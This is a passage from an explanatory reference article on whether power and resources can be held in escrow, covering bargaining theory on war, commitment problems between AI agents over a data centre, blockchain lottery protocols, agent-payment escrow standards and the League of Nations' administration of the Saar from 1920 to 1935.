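# Whether control over power and resources can be held in escrow

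## Why a lottery over an indivisible stake needs a holder

Rivals who dispute something that only one of them can have can draw lots instead of fighting, as long as the loser then gives it up. When the prize is money, escrow makes the loser's promise safe because a third party holds the money until an agreed event decides who gets it. Whether escrow could do the same for territory, armies, computing power or AI systems is an open question. The theory behind it comes mostly from political scientists who study why wars start, and AI researchers have since applied it to bargaining between AI systems.

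Two AI agents, programs that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision, might have different owners and dispute control of one large data centre. They could split its computing time but not the final administrator rights, and whichever agent has those rights can later lock the other out. Control therefore goes entirely to one side. In this section, the stake is the thing in dispute, and the draw is the lottery, or any other agreed contest with an uncertain result, that decides who gets it.

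*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out what a draw offers such rivals, using two states and a piece of territory instead of the agents and their data centre. One state wins a war with probability p, the other with 1 − p, and the war destroys a share d of the territory's value whoever wins. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the first state and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the second. If p is 0.5, d is 0.2 and the whole data centre is worth 1, each agent can expect 0.4 from fighting and 0.5 from a fair coin toss, which gives the same chance of winning but destroys nothing.

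A lottery between unequal rivals should favour the stronger one. An agent that would win the fight seven times in ten values fighting at 0.56, so it would reject an even toss. A lottery weighted 70 to 30 is worth 0.7 to that agent and 0.3 to the weaker one, which would expect only 0.24 from war. Any weight between 0.56 and 0.76 in the stronger agent's favour is better than war for both, and the width of that range is d, the waste they avoid by not fighting.

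Eleven years earlier, James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* had set out the puzzle that the draw answers. War is a costly lottery, so rational rivals should always be able to find a bargain that both prefer. In his example, two people can divide $100 between them or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. This reasoning requires a divisible prize. Fearon granted that an indivisible one, such as a throne, could in principle leave the rivals without an acceptable split, but he doubted that this explained many wars, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families. Powell went further, arguing that a costless draw with the same odds as the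 war is always better than the war, so indivisibility never removes the better deal and something else must explain the fighting.

His answer is the commitment problem: a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Before the toss each agent compares 0.5 with 0.4 and agrees. After the toss the loser has nothing, and an attack is still worth 0.4 to it if the odds have not moved. The winner knows this too, and gets ready for a fight. Powell compares the draw with binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute both save money by going to an arbitrator, provided each has roughly the chance of winning that it would have had in court. If the losing firm can then go to court anyway, or ignore the award, the arbitrator has saved them nothing. (Powell finds the same inability to bind oneself behind other kinds of war, above all where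 power shifts fast.)

The argument assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each agent put its own chance of winning at 0.7, each would value war at 0.56, and no single draw could give that much to both. Escrow does not resolve that disagreement. The argument also assumes that neither side values the other's losses for their own sake. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on AI and great-power rivalry that its author labels speculative, treats agents who do as an exception to the rule that a weighted lottery beats a costly fight, but calls the case fairly contrived. That may be true of carefully designed programs, but spite is less rare among human enemies.

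Computer scientists have also used the weighted coin. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied automated agents that different designers build for different ends. When two agents' goals cannot both come true, the agents flip a weighted coin to decide whose goal they will achieve. Rules that its designer fixed beforehand control everything a program does, so it seems more likely than a person to keep a promise, but the designer can rewrite those rules. Zlotkin and Rosenschein want protocols that give designers no reason to do so, and they prefer protocols that need no central decision-maker. What the loser could do afterwards hardly matters in one of their examples, a table of toy blocks, but it matters a great deal when the stake is a data centre.

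### When the loser abides

How strong is the loser's temptation? The following extension of the example is this reference's own, not Powell's. Suppose the draw has gone against one agent. If it abides by the result, it gets 0. If it fights, it gets

q(1 − d) − k − C

where q is its chance of winning a fight after the draw, d is the share of the stake's value that the fight destroys, k is the fight's cost to the loser itself, and C is its collateral, meaning something other than the stake that it forfeits by breaking the deal. It abides only if

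q(1 − d) ≤ k + C.

If d stays at 0.2, k is 0.05 and C is 0.15, the right-hand side is 0.2 and q can be at most 0.25. A loser with a better than one in four chance of winning a fight does better by fighting.

The formula needs k and C because destruction, d, only reduces the prize, and a party that has already lost the draw has no prize to lose. Even if a war ruined nine tenths of the data centre, a loser with even odds of winning the war would have an expected gain of 0.05 if it lost nothing by attacking. Only a loss that it suffers whether or not it wins can deter it. Without the collateral, the limit on q falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. Two equal rivals whose odds the draw has not changed would each have to put up collateral of 0.35, more than a third of what they are fighting over, and someone would have to keep that collateral safe as well.

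A simple rule sets q equal to the loser's share of total capability after the draw. Suppose each agent has 30 units of its own (servers elsewhere, money, allies) and the data centre adds 40 units to whoever runs it. While neither runs it, they are equally capable and p is 0.5. Once the winner has it, the winner commands 70 units out of 100 and the loser 30, so q is 0.3 and the loser still gains by fighting, though only by 0.04. At these values of d, k and C, the loser of a draw between equals accepts the result when the stake makes up at least half of all the capability in play. Handing over a very powerful stake therefore does much to secure the result, and the difficulty is getting it handed over.

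If one agent was already running the data centre when the two drew lots, it still has 70 of the 100 units after losing the draw, because nothing has moved. Fighting is now worth 0.36 to it. It also keeps using the stake while the fight lasts, which the formula leaves out. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) model this benefit in *Stall Wars*. Their opening case is the Tamil Tigers, who lost Sri Lanka's civil war after a quarter of a century but governed territory for more than two decades of it, with working courts and a bank. In the model, a weak and impatient side that holds most of the disputed good may fight a stronger, more patient rival to keep what it has a little longer. A promise to hand the good over on a fixed date does not help, since the impatient side would rather fight when the date arrives. Spaniel and colleagues see the weighted coin flip over an indivisible stake as the same sort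 of remedy, because it would waste nothing but is not credible. In the data-centre example, if continued use during the fight were worth 0.1 to the loser, the highest safe value of q would drop from 0.25 to 0.125.

A side's share of capability is only a rough guide to whether it will win. Defenders on prepared ground do better than their numbers, and so do attackers who achieve surprise. The loser may also be able to wreck the stake even if it can't take it, and it could use that threat to reopen the bargaining. The loser's residual capacity is its ability after the draw to retake, rebuild or destroy the stake, and q measures only its ability to retake it.

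### What a holder adds

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitment devices that change a party's incentives, such as a penalty, from those that remove an option, as when a commander burns his own boats. Collateral works as a penalty, because the loser can still fight but would forfeit the collateral. Escrow removes an option, because once a holder has the stake, the loser can no longer keep it just by refusing to hand it over.

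Several groups hope that an AI agent could remove the option by itself, with no third party. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions the other side can audit. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them will come to dominate, and rely partly on AI tools for self-commitment to enforce it. The uncertain race replaces the coin, and the side that comes out ahead has to share its resources.

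These ideas would make a holder unnecessary if they worked. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the practical infrastructure for trust between agents as an open problem, though it allows that advanced systems may have new ways to make credible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that the power to bind oneself can make conflict worse, because two parties may each lock in demands that the other cannot meet. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, is not enough to tell how the model will behave. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the bargaining model to conflict between humanity and AI of broadly human ability, presents commitment problems as especially likely in that case. A rival who cannot verify the other side's promise has reason to want a third party to hold the stake.

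A house sale shows what the holder has to do. The buyer does not want to pay before she has the title, and the seller does not want to sign the title away before he has the money. So the buyer deposits the price with an escrow agent, and the seller deposits the signed deed. The agent may not spend the money or live in the house. The two parties have agreed in writing on a release condition, such as the buyer's inspection and loan going through by a certain date. If the condition is met, the agent sends the money to the seller and the deed to the buyer. Otherwise, the agent returns both deposits. Neither party has to trust the other, and a buyer who changes her mind after the condition is met cannot withhold the money, because it has already left her account.

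The agent could still steal the money. The main safeguards are outside the escrow: courts, licences, insurance, and the agent's desire for future clients. The deed can stand in for the house in escrow because the police and the courts will act on it.

Those supports are missing when the stake is a data centre or an army, and whoever holds an army can use it to keep it. The loser's formula also applies to the holder. Suppose the holder has no capability of its own but can run the data centre while it waits for the draw. When the winner comes to collect, the holder has 40 units against the winner's 30, since the loser has no reason to help either of them. The holder's chance of keeping the stake is about 0.57, and its expected gain after the cost of the fight is about 0.41, which is more than either rival stood to gain from going to war in the first place. A holder that cannot run the centre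 has nothing to gain from cheating, but it also has no means of stopping the loser from raiding the centre.

States have solved this problem at home. *Freeing Thucydides* points to citizens, whose contracts the state enforces, and to the American states, which created a federal government and gave it control of hard power. According to the essay, rival great powers have never had an institution they would trust with the force needed to bind them. The essay conjectures that an AI with control of weapons and strong guarantees that it will follow fixed rules could one day be that institution, provided that AIs can construct the deal and people trust them.

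These problems are much worse for some stakes than for others. Five questions distinguish the stakes, though the answers for a single stake may point in different directions.

1. Can the stake leave its owner? A deposit of money leaves nothing behind with the depositor. Skills, loyalties and copies of a file may stay where they were.
2. Can the holder use it? The escrow agent's promise not to spend the money is only as good as the courts behind it. Where there is no court, a holder who is physically unable to use the stake is safer than one who has sworn not to.
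3. Does the stake keep its value while the holder has it? If it decays, both sides have reason to rush the draw, and the winner may collect something no longer worth the price of the deal.
4. What residual capacity remains with the loser? This sets q, and with it the collateral needed to make the loser abide.
5. How fast can the loser use that capacity? A loser who would need two years to rebuild gives the winner time to notice and respond. One who needs an afternoon does not.

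## Tokens: a coin toss with deposits on a blockchain

Money on a blockchain is easier to put in escrow than any other stake. A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers keep jointly, without a bank. On Bitcoin, a payer can attach conditions to a payment, and the network enforces them. *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) uses such conditions to build a lottery between two strangers in which no third party holds the money.

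The blockchain version builds on a coin toss that the cryptographer Manuel Blum designed for two people on the telephone. Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1, and Alice wins if the choices match. The toss is fair as long as at least one of them chooses at random and neither sees the other's choice before choosing. Since someone has to speak first, each begins by sending a commitment, which fixes their choice without revealing it. In practice the commitment is a hash, a short fingerprint of a longer text. Anyone can check that a text fits its fingerprint, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the text or find a second text that fits it.

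Blum's toss leaves two gaps. A player who has seen the other's choice, and so knows that it has lost, can refuse to open its own box. A player who does open it can still refuse to pay. The lottery closes both gaps in five steps:

1. Alice and Bob each pick a secret string of random bits, either 128 or 129 bits long. The length is the player's hidden choice. Each publishes the hash of the string and locks a deposit of two coins, which the player gets back by publishing the string itself. Each also signs a payment that hands the deposit to the opponent, but this payment becomes valid only after a deadline.
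2. Each contributes a bet of one coin to a joint payment. Alice can collect the two coins by presenting both strings if their lengths match, and Bob can collect them if the lengths differ.
3. Both wait until the ledger has confirmed the joint payment. Until then either can take its bet back, which does no harm because neither knows the result.
4. Both publish their strings and recover their deposits. The winner uses the two strings to collect the pot.
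5. If one player stays silent past the deadline, the other takes the silent player's deposit.

The players also call off the game if their two hashes are identical. Otherwise Alice could copy Bob's hash without knowing his string, wait for him to publish it, publish the same string, and win every time.

The deposit has to be twice the bet. Suppose Alice has published her string and Bob sees that he has lost. Without deposits, he could freeze the pot by withholding his string, because nobody can collect it without both strings. Bob would gain nothing, but Alice would lose her coin, and Andrychowicz and colleagues expected some players to do this out of nastiness. With deposits, Bob loses one coin if he publishes and three if he does not. If he does not, Alice loses her frozen bet but receives his two-coin deposit, so she ends up one coin ahead, as if she had collected the pot. The team carried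 out the payments on the real Bitcoin network.

In a lottery among N people, each must deposit N(N − 1) times the bet, so ten players who bet one coin each would have to lock up ninety coins apiece to play for a pot of ten. Later designs, including the one in *Zero-Collateral Lotteries in Bitcoin and Ethereum* (2016), were meant to remove this burden. With two players, no extra deposit is needed if the contract pays the whole pot to the one who published when the other did not, because the silent player forfeits the bet.

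### Why silence needs a price

A cleverer protocol would not remove the reason for the deposits. In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) proved that two parties cannot produce a perfectly fair coin just by exchanging messages if one of them may stop early. An honest party must still settle on a result if the other goes silent, so at every point in the exchange each party has a fallback bit, the one it would announce if it heard nothing more. Before the first message the two fallbacks are independent and match only by chance. By the end they must match most of the time, or the parties have not tossed a common coin. Some message along the way must therefore make them more likely to match. A cheat can play honestly up to that point and look at its own fallback. If the bit is the one it wants, it sends one more message and then quits. Otherwise it quits at once.

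Cleve lists 4r + 1 strategies of this kind for a protocol of r rounds. If the parties' results match with probability ½ + ε, at least one of the strategies shifts the honest party's result by ε/(4r + 1) or more. When the results always match, ε is ½, so one of them shifts the result of a ten-round protocol by at least 1.2 percentage points. The cheating party needs no unusual computing power. Protocols that Cleve cites can keep a group's coin almost fair while fewer than half of its members cheat, but they don't cover a group of two, where one cheating member is half the group.

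How much this matters depends on the protocol. Suppose the parties toss once with locked boxes, and agree that if one goes silent the other will flip a coin alone. A cheat who opens second wins half the time outright, quits the other half, and wins half of those, which leaves the honest party a one in four chance. In the example of the two equal agents and their data centre, either would rather fight than accept less than a 40 per cent chance, so the honest one should refuse this toss. Both would still prefer the draw to a fight if the bias were only one or two percentage points. Adding rounds reduces the bias, and Cleve describes a protocol in which it shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

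A simpler solution is to count silence as a loss, so that a cheat who quits can only lower its own chance of winning. But someone has to make the quitter give up the prize. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite the lack of such enforcement as one reason online gamblers kept using websites as trusted parties, even though some operators had abused that trust. The joint payment provides the enforcement, because both bets have left their owners before either player learns the result. *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) extends the principle beyond lotteries by making anyone who quits a joint computation after learning its output pay the others a fixed sum.

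### Who could take the pot back

Escrow works in this case because the ledger entry is the asset. A bitcoin belongs to whoever the network's record assigns it to, so Bob keeps no part of his coin when he locks it. The holder is a condition written into a payment, so no person holds the money who might be tempted to take it. Bob still has his computers and lawyers, but they can't help him collect the pot without Alice's signature.

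Bob could still attack the ledger. Computers called miners compete to add a block of payments about every ten minutes, and the network accepts the chain of blocks that took the most computing work. Someone with more than half of the computing power can secretly build a different chain, starting from before the joint payment, and then publish it. Bob would get his own coin back this way but not Alice's, because even a majority of the computing power cannot forge her signature. He could also keep Alice's string off the new chain until the deadline, so that she appears to have stayed silent, and claim her deposit.

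*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) calculates how large a prize such a ledger can protect. To deter an attack, the ledger must make it cost more than it yields. That cost depends on how much computing power the honest miners run, and competition leads them to add more until they spend all that the network pays them. In the base case, the victim waits an hour before treating a payment as final, and the attacker spends another hour making payments that it means to cancel. The cheapest attack then costs about as much as the network pays its miners for 20 blocks, so the payment per block must be at least 5 per cent of what an attacker could gain. Protecting $1 billion would take $50 million per block, or about $2.6 trillion a year.

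Bitcoin paid its miners an average of about $250,000 per block in the years before Budish wrote, which by this calculation protects about $5 million. Extending the two hours to a week raises the figure to around $280 million, because a longer attack costs more. These figures are based on gross costs, but the attacker also collects the payments for the blocks on its own chain. Budish shows that under ideal conditions those payments would cover the whole cost.

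Bitcoin has carried far larger sums than that. Budish's explanation is that miners use specialised machines that are good for nothing else, so if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency, the attacker's machines would lose their value too. This raises the cost of an attack by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000, from $5 million to between $5 billion and $50 billion. But this protection depends on the attacker caring about the currency's price, and Budish notes that someone might attack in order to make it collapse. Two states contesting a strategic asset would have little reason to protect the currency's value.

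Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, dropped mining in 2022. Participants now lock up coins, vote on the record in proportion to the amount they locked, and lose the coins if they cheat. This is called "proof of stake", where "stake" means the locked coins and not the thing in dispute. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) proves that such a system can punish the attacker without also punishing honest participants if messages arrive within a known time, honest participants stay online, and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the locked coins.

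Each condition matters. If honest participants may drop offline, an attacker with half of the resources can pretend it never heard from the other half and later publish its own version of events. Latecomers cannot tell which half lied, so any rule that punishes liars could also punish honest participants. If messages can take arbitrarily long, an attacker with one third can give two groups conflicting versions of events and sell its coins before the groups discover the conflict. Budish roughly describes an attacker with two thirds as controlling the ledger's legal system. Hostile powers might well cut each other's cables and be able to buy two thirds of the locked coins.

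An attacker may not need a majority. Whoever assembles a block chooses which payments go into it and in what order, and can profit from the choice. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Crapis and colleagues) uses this problem to illustrate the security risks of letting AI agents bind themselves through blockchains. A lottery with a deadline is exposed to this problem, because even an honest player forfeits the deposit if its string does not reach the ledger in time.

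### A token for a data centre

Suppose the two agents' owners create a token, a ledger entry like a coin, and declare that whoever owns it owns the data centre. They lock the token in a contract, hold the coin toss, and within hours the token belongs to the winner. The contract held only the token in escrow, not the data centre itself.

If courts recognise the token, transferring it may be enough, since a judge can send officers to change the locks. Without court enforcement, a loser that was running the centre before the draw still runs it, because its staff are in the building and its passwords work. Transferring the token does not reduce what the loser could gain by refusing to leave, though the public record of who won would make it harder for the loser to find allies or customers. A contract could also hold the administrator's password, but whoever has the machines can wipe them and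 start again unless the chips prevent it.

The contract can check a signature or whether a string matches a hash, but it can't check whether the guards have left the building. Someone has to report that, and the contract will release the token or the money based on their report.

### Escrow for AI agents' payments

AI agents that pay for one another's services face the same gap. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* compares the main payment standards as they stood in early 2026. Coinbase's x402 moves money between programs over the web and had processed more than 100 million payments by late 2025. Google's Agent Payment Protocol uses signed mandates to show what an agent had permission to spend. Of the standards the article compares, only ERC-8183, a draft for Ethereum, holds the money until someone has judged the work.

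*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines a job with three roles. The client locks the budget in a contract and can no longer withdraw it at will. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash. The evaluator, whom the client names when creating the job, either marks the work complete, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If nobody has decided by the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund. Optional add-on contracts can block other steps in the job, but under the standard they must not interfere with this refund.

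If the evaluator does nothing until the job expires, the provider goes unpaid and the client gets its money back, even if the work was submitted on time. The standard also lets the client act as its own evaluator, so a client can take delivery, reject the work and keep the money. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes and that there is no appeal. For valuable jobs, they recommend evaluators who have a reputation or money to lose. An evaluator can also be a program that checks a mathematical proof. This removes the need for trust when a program can verify the result, as with a long calculation, but not when the work is a legal brief or a market study.

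The opposite fraud is possible too. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a contributor described a provider who also controls the evaluator through a second address. The provider collects the money and the client gets nothing, while the record shows a normal, completed job. This works only if the client chooses a bad evaluator, but agents that hire strangers at high speed will sometimes do so.

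The sample contract published with the standard has a different weakness, because its administrator can replace the code while the contract holds clients' money. The administrator can also change the platform's fee at any time, up to the whole budget when the evaluator's fee is zero, and the contract applies whatever fee is in force when the evaluator approves the work. An administrator with these powers is a holder who can use the deposit. Other implementations can omit the powers, so anyone who relies on a contract as a neutral holder needs to check whether its author did.

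These risks may be acceptable for small jobs, since a client can spread its work over many providers and a cheated party loses only one fee. But the owner of a disputed data centre makes a single deal, and the whole stake depends on one evaluator's report.

### Tokens as collateral

If the data centre cannot go into escrow, the rivals for it could put up collateral instead. The economist Oliver Williamson's 1983 article *Credible Commitments* analyses why firms post such collateral, which he called hostages. A buyer who would lose something valuable by cancelling an order gives its supplier the confidence to invest in specialised equipment, and gets a better price for doing so. A good hostage matters more to the giver than to the holder, because a holder who wants it may find an excuse to keep it. Williamson's example is a king who loves his two daughters equally and should send the ugly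 one, since her captor is less likely to want to keep her.

Two years later the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, in *Contract Law and the State of Nature*, asked how people could rely on one another's promises without a state. Besides hostages, he considered collateral, which both sides value. Collateral is easier to find than a hostage, but the holder has more reason to keep it. A ledger contract seems to solve this problem, because it can hold money that both sides want without using any of it. Kronman's other two methods were tying one's own hands, as AI agents that bind themselves would, and merging the parties' interests.

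On the earlier figures, a loser with an even chance of winning a fight (q = 0.5) must have deposited 0.35 of the stake's value. Neither side knows beforehand who will lose, so both must post deposits, which together lock up 0.7 of the value of what they are fighting over. A loser who already runs the centre, with q = 0.7, would need a deposit of 0.51. Either side may be unable to raise that much without selling the assets that make it a serious rival.

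The deposits would also have to stay locked for a long time. The lottery can return deposits within hours because a losing player has no further move. A loser that gets its collateral back after five years will continue to accept the result only if it has become too weak to gain from a fight.

Someone must also tell the contract that the loser has attacked. An evaluator could do this, but it would have the weaknesses already described. The contract could instead return the loser's collateral only when the winner signs to release it, which removes the evaluator but lets the winner demand a payment for its signature. If the winner also had to lock up a deposit that only the loser's signature could release, each side would have leverage over the other, but either could destroy the other's money out of spite by refusing to sign.

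The arrangement might still work for two companies arguing over a data centre, because the winner would be one firm among many and the forfeited coins would buy the same things whoever ran the centre. But the stake could be large enough to give the winner power over the economy, as some expect of the most advanced AI. That winner might tax away the loser's money, replace the currency, or make things that no one can buy with it. The loser would therefore have to value its deposit less. If it fought the result and won, it would decide what money is worth and could restore what it had forfeited.

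Let v be the share of its collateral's value that the loser expects to enjoy if it keeps the deal, and w the share that it could restore to itself after winning a fight. It abides only if

vC ≥ q(1 − d) − k + qwC.

If money keeps its full value and a forfeit is final (v = 1, w = 0), the collateral needed is 0.35, as before. If a loser who fights and wins could recover its whole forfeited deposit (w = 1), this doubles to 0.7. If the loser also expects the winner of the toss to erode a fifth of the money's value (v = 0.8), it must post about 1.17, more than the stake is worth. Once v falls to 0.5, no deposit is enough, because each additional coin adds at least as much to what the loser hopes to recover by fighting as to what it keeps by abiding.

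The rivals could look for collateral that the winner cannot devalue, such as land or goods in a country beyond its reach. A blockchain contract cannot hold land or goods, so the rivals would need a holder with people in that country.

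## Territory: the Saar under the League of Nations, 1920–1935

From 1920 to 1935 the League of Nations, the association of states that the victors founded after the First World War, held the Saar in a form of escrow. The Saar is a coal basin of about 1,900 square kilometres on the border between France and Germany, and nearly 700,000 people lived there when the war began. Both countries claimed it. The League governed the territory through a commission until the inhabitants voted on their future in 1935, then handed it to the country they chose.

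### An arbitrator with a government

According to *The Future Position of the Saar* (van der Goes van Naters, 1953), a report for the Council of Europe, French negotiators at the 1919 peace conference asked for the border of 1814, which ran through the coalfield, and if possible for the rest of the coalfield. They argued that French industry needed the coal, that Germany owed it for the French mines its army had wrecked, and that many Saarlanders still felt French. The German government wanted to keep a German-speaking region, and the people of Saarbrücken petitioned to stay German. President Wilson refused to give France people who did not want to join it. He ordered his ship to Brest, and American officials said he was thinking of going home.

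Wilson gave way on the coal and offered an arbitration commission to settle disputes between Germany and the French managers of the mines. Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, objected that such a court could not administer anything and would only bring endless lawsuits. Wilson then proposed giving the arbitrators the powers of a government, and the French agreed. Powell's difficulty with arbitration between rivals was that the loser can ignore the ruling, but in the Saar the arbitrators would already be running the police, the courts and the tax office when they ruled.

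The Treaty of Versailles gave France the Saar's coal mines outright, as compensation for its own ruined mines, so the coal was never held in escrow. The US State Department's *Section IV.—Saar Basin (Art. 45 to 50)*, an annotated text of the treaty, records that Germany had instead offered a share in other German mines and guaranteed deliveries of coal. The Allies refused because they wanted the payment to punish Germany as well as supply France. Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes cause many wars, partly because sides can make trades like this one, in which one side takes the part that can be divided and leaves the rest. But a country that knows when its control will end has reason to extract as much as it can before then, and one French association did urge the utmost exploitation of the mines until the last possible moment.

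Only sovereignty over the Saar remained, and even that could have been split. Officials were to count the votes district by district, and the League could give part of the territory to France and part to Germany. A split would have been costly, since a border through the coalfield would have cut through its mines and railways.

### What the commission controlled

The peace treaties provided for votes in several other disputed regions, but those took place within eighteen months. The Saar's vote was to come after fifteen years, and its commission had far more to do. The League's Council appointed five commissioners: a French citizen, a native of the Saar who was not French, and three people from countries other than France and Germany. The US State Department's *Chapter II.—Government of the territory of the Saar Basin (16 to 33)* lists their powers. They took over all the powers of the German,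 Prussian and Bavarian governments there. They appointed and dismissed officials, ran the railways and canals, and alone could raise taxes. As the escrow holder, the commission therefore controlled the territory itself, whereas owning a token for a data centre does not give the owner control of the data centre.

Because the commissioners had to use the Saar in order to govern it, the treaty limited what they could take out of it. They had to spend its taxes on the territory. They could recruit local police but no soldiers, and nobody could build fortifications. The League Council appointed them for a year at a time and could remove them. The territory kept its value under their government. Housing, schools and communications improved, and the commission had a considerable budget surplus when it left, though van der Goes van Naters attributes this mainly to the Saar's open market.

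The commission did not control some powers in the Saar. France owned the mines and controlled customs, and from 1923 the franc was the only legal currency. In 1934, more than half of the civil servants were still former German officials.

In its early years the commission also leaned towards France, one of the claimants. Its first chairman, a French civil servant named Rault, was slow to recruit local police and relied on French troops. When the miners struck for a hundred days in 1923, he raised the number of troops to 6,000, and the commission threatened five years in prison for anyone who spoke contemptuously of the League, its members or the local government. After protests abroad the commissioners replaced this decree with a milder one, and the League's Council summoned them to explain. Pressure from the Council brought the number of French troops down to 1,800 by 1924. Rault resigned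 in 1926, and a Canadian and then two Englishmen followed him as chairman. France withdrew its garrison in 1927, and a small railway guard left in 1930.

### The vote of January 1935

The treaty gave the inhabitants three choices: to keep the League's government, to join France or to join Germany. Voters had to be over twenty and to have lived in the territory on 28 June 1919, when the treaty was signed. According to the US State Department's *Chapter III.—Plebiscite (34 to 40)*, the League was then to decide, taking the voters' wishes into account. An escrow agent has no such discretion, and the League gave up its own by agreeing beforehand to follow the result.

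The League of Nations' *The League from Year to Year (1934)* (1935) explains that the League could also win the vote, since it would go from trustee to sovereign if the voters chose to keep the existing government. Few people would hire an escrow agent who might end up owning the property. The French delegate reduced this worry by declaring that France would not object if the Saarlanders chose the League and later wanted to rejoin Germany.

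A separate commission of a Swiss, a Dutchman and a Swede organised the vote, and France and Germany each paid five million francs towards it. Both governments promised not to put pressure on voters or take reprisals. By then the Saar's governing commission could no longer trust its own police. Most officials belonged to the Deutsche Front, the Nazi-led alliance that campaigned for Germany, or were afraid of it. In December 1934 France asked the League to take responsibility for order and offered not to join any force, since Germany could not take part either. Britain and Italy agreed to send troops if other countries did too and if Germany consented, which it did. The force had 3,300 soldiers: 1,500 from Britain, 1,300 from Italy and 250 each from the Netherlands and Sweden. A British officer, Major-General Brind, commanded it under the authority of the governing commission, and all of it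 had arrived by 22 December.

In the plebiscite of 13 January 1935, Germany received 477,119 votes, continued League rule 46,613 and France 2,124. Germany won about 90 per cent of the vote overall and at least 83 per cent in every district, so splitting the territory never became an issue. Neutral officials presided over the polling stations and counted the ballots. But Sarah Wambaugh, the American expert who advised the organisers, wrote that there was a great deal of fear, chiefly because of boycotts by the Deutsche Front and its followers. Van der Goes van Naters accepts her account and still thinks that most Saarlanders genuinely wanted to rejoin Germany.

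Four days after the vote, the League's Council awarded the whole territory to Germany. On 1 March 1935, Baron Aloisi, the Italian chairman of the Council's Saar committee, handed it to Wilhelm Frick, the German interior minister.

Germany had to buy back the mines. The Allies' first draft of the treaty made the territory the collateral, so France would keep the Saar if Germany had not paid within six months of the valuation. The final text dropped this clause and made the debt a charge on German assets. In December 1934, six weeks before the vote, the two governments agreed on a price of 900 million francs for the mines and railways. Germany would pay part of this in the French banknotes it collected when the mark replaced the franc, and the rest in coal over five years. The notes and other foreign money came to 288.8 million francs. By the end of March 1940, according to the US State Department,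 Germany had paid 855.3 million.

### Why the League let go

Nobody at the League tried to keep the Saar, so the records cannot show what would have stopped an attempt. One explanation for why nobody tried is that the five commissioners had little to gain. They could not keep the taxes, the Council could dismiss them, and their salaries together came to no more than 175,000 francs a year. This explains the commissioners' restraint well, but the Council's less well, because the Council could have become sovereign of a rich coalfield, although its member governments would then have had to pay for the territory's defence.

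The League also needed the support of stronger states to hold a vote at all. A United Nations survey of earlier international forces describes a vote that the League planned in 1921 for Vilna, a city that Poland and Lithuania both claimed. The League had arranged for about 1,800 soldiers from several countries, but Switzerland refused to let them cross its territory and the League gave up the plan. Troops did reach the Saar, but they were there with Germany's consent, and the commission could not have used them to keep the territory from Germany.

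The territory's small size explains more. In 1934 the German government was asking for an army of 300,000 men, and a British compromise plan had begun with 200,000. The commission had a few thousand police and foreign soldiers. Unlike the data centre, the Saar gave its holder almost nothing to fight with. Even greedy commissioners, with no foreign state watching them, would have had to give it up when Germany demanded it.

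### Why France abided

The vote did not weaken the French army, which had occupied the Saar in 1918 and could have returned within days. France's chance of winning a fight, q, was as high as before, so the case looks dangerous under the loser's formula.

But k, the cost of the fight to the loser as a share of the stake's value, was much higher than the 0.05 of the data-centre example, because a war with Germany would have cost France far more than the Saar was worth. If it had cost only twice as much, k would have been 2. The expected prize, q(1 − d), can never be more than 1, so France would have had no reason to fight even if it was certain to win.

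The French also valued the Saar less than they had in 1919. Most of the public was indifferent, some industrialists wanted to be rid of competition from the Saar, and in 1931 the government refused to pay for a campaign there. The buy-back left France with something if it lost. Let s be what the loser receives for accepting the result. It then abides if

q(1 − d) ≤ k + C + s.

France was to receive about two thirds of the 900 million francs as coal over the following five years, and a French attack would have ended the deliveries. The coal still owed therefore worked as collateral that France did not have to deposit. Payment in instalments was also a risk for France, because Germany could have stopped delivering once it had the territory, but it continued until the war.

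French leaders may also have hoped that giving up the Saar would bring peace. Hitler had told a rally in 1933 that the Saar was the only territorial question between France and Germany. Pierre Laval, the French foreign minister, told the League that France had shown its respect for treaties by agreeing beforehand to accept the vote. Papers Past's *Saar Transfer*, a news report from that week, reports that Laval was convinced Hitler did not intend reprisals.

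The people who had voted against Germany had no army to protect them. The League had obtained a promise that there would be no reprisals, but the special court that heard complaints closed a year after the transfer. About 3,300 Saarlanders and 800 refugees from Germany who had been living in the Saar fled to France as soon as they knew the result.

The transfer added little to Germany's power at first. The Saar had just over one per cent of Germany's population, and its coal went into a German market that already had too much. Before 1935 the Saar had sold five million tons to France, and German buyers could not make up for the loss. The day before the transfer, the two governments agreed that the territory belonged to the demilitarised zone along the Rhine, which German troops entered a year later. During the Second World War, 200,000 Saarlanders served in the German forces.

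France abided by the settlement as long as the Saar was not worth a war. In 1945, after Germany's defeat, French troops occupied the territory again, and France brought it into its customs and currency area. The Saar rejoined Germany only in 1957, after its inhabitants voted against a plan to place it under European supervision.

### A vote with a predictable winner

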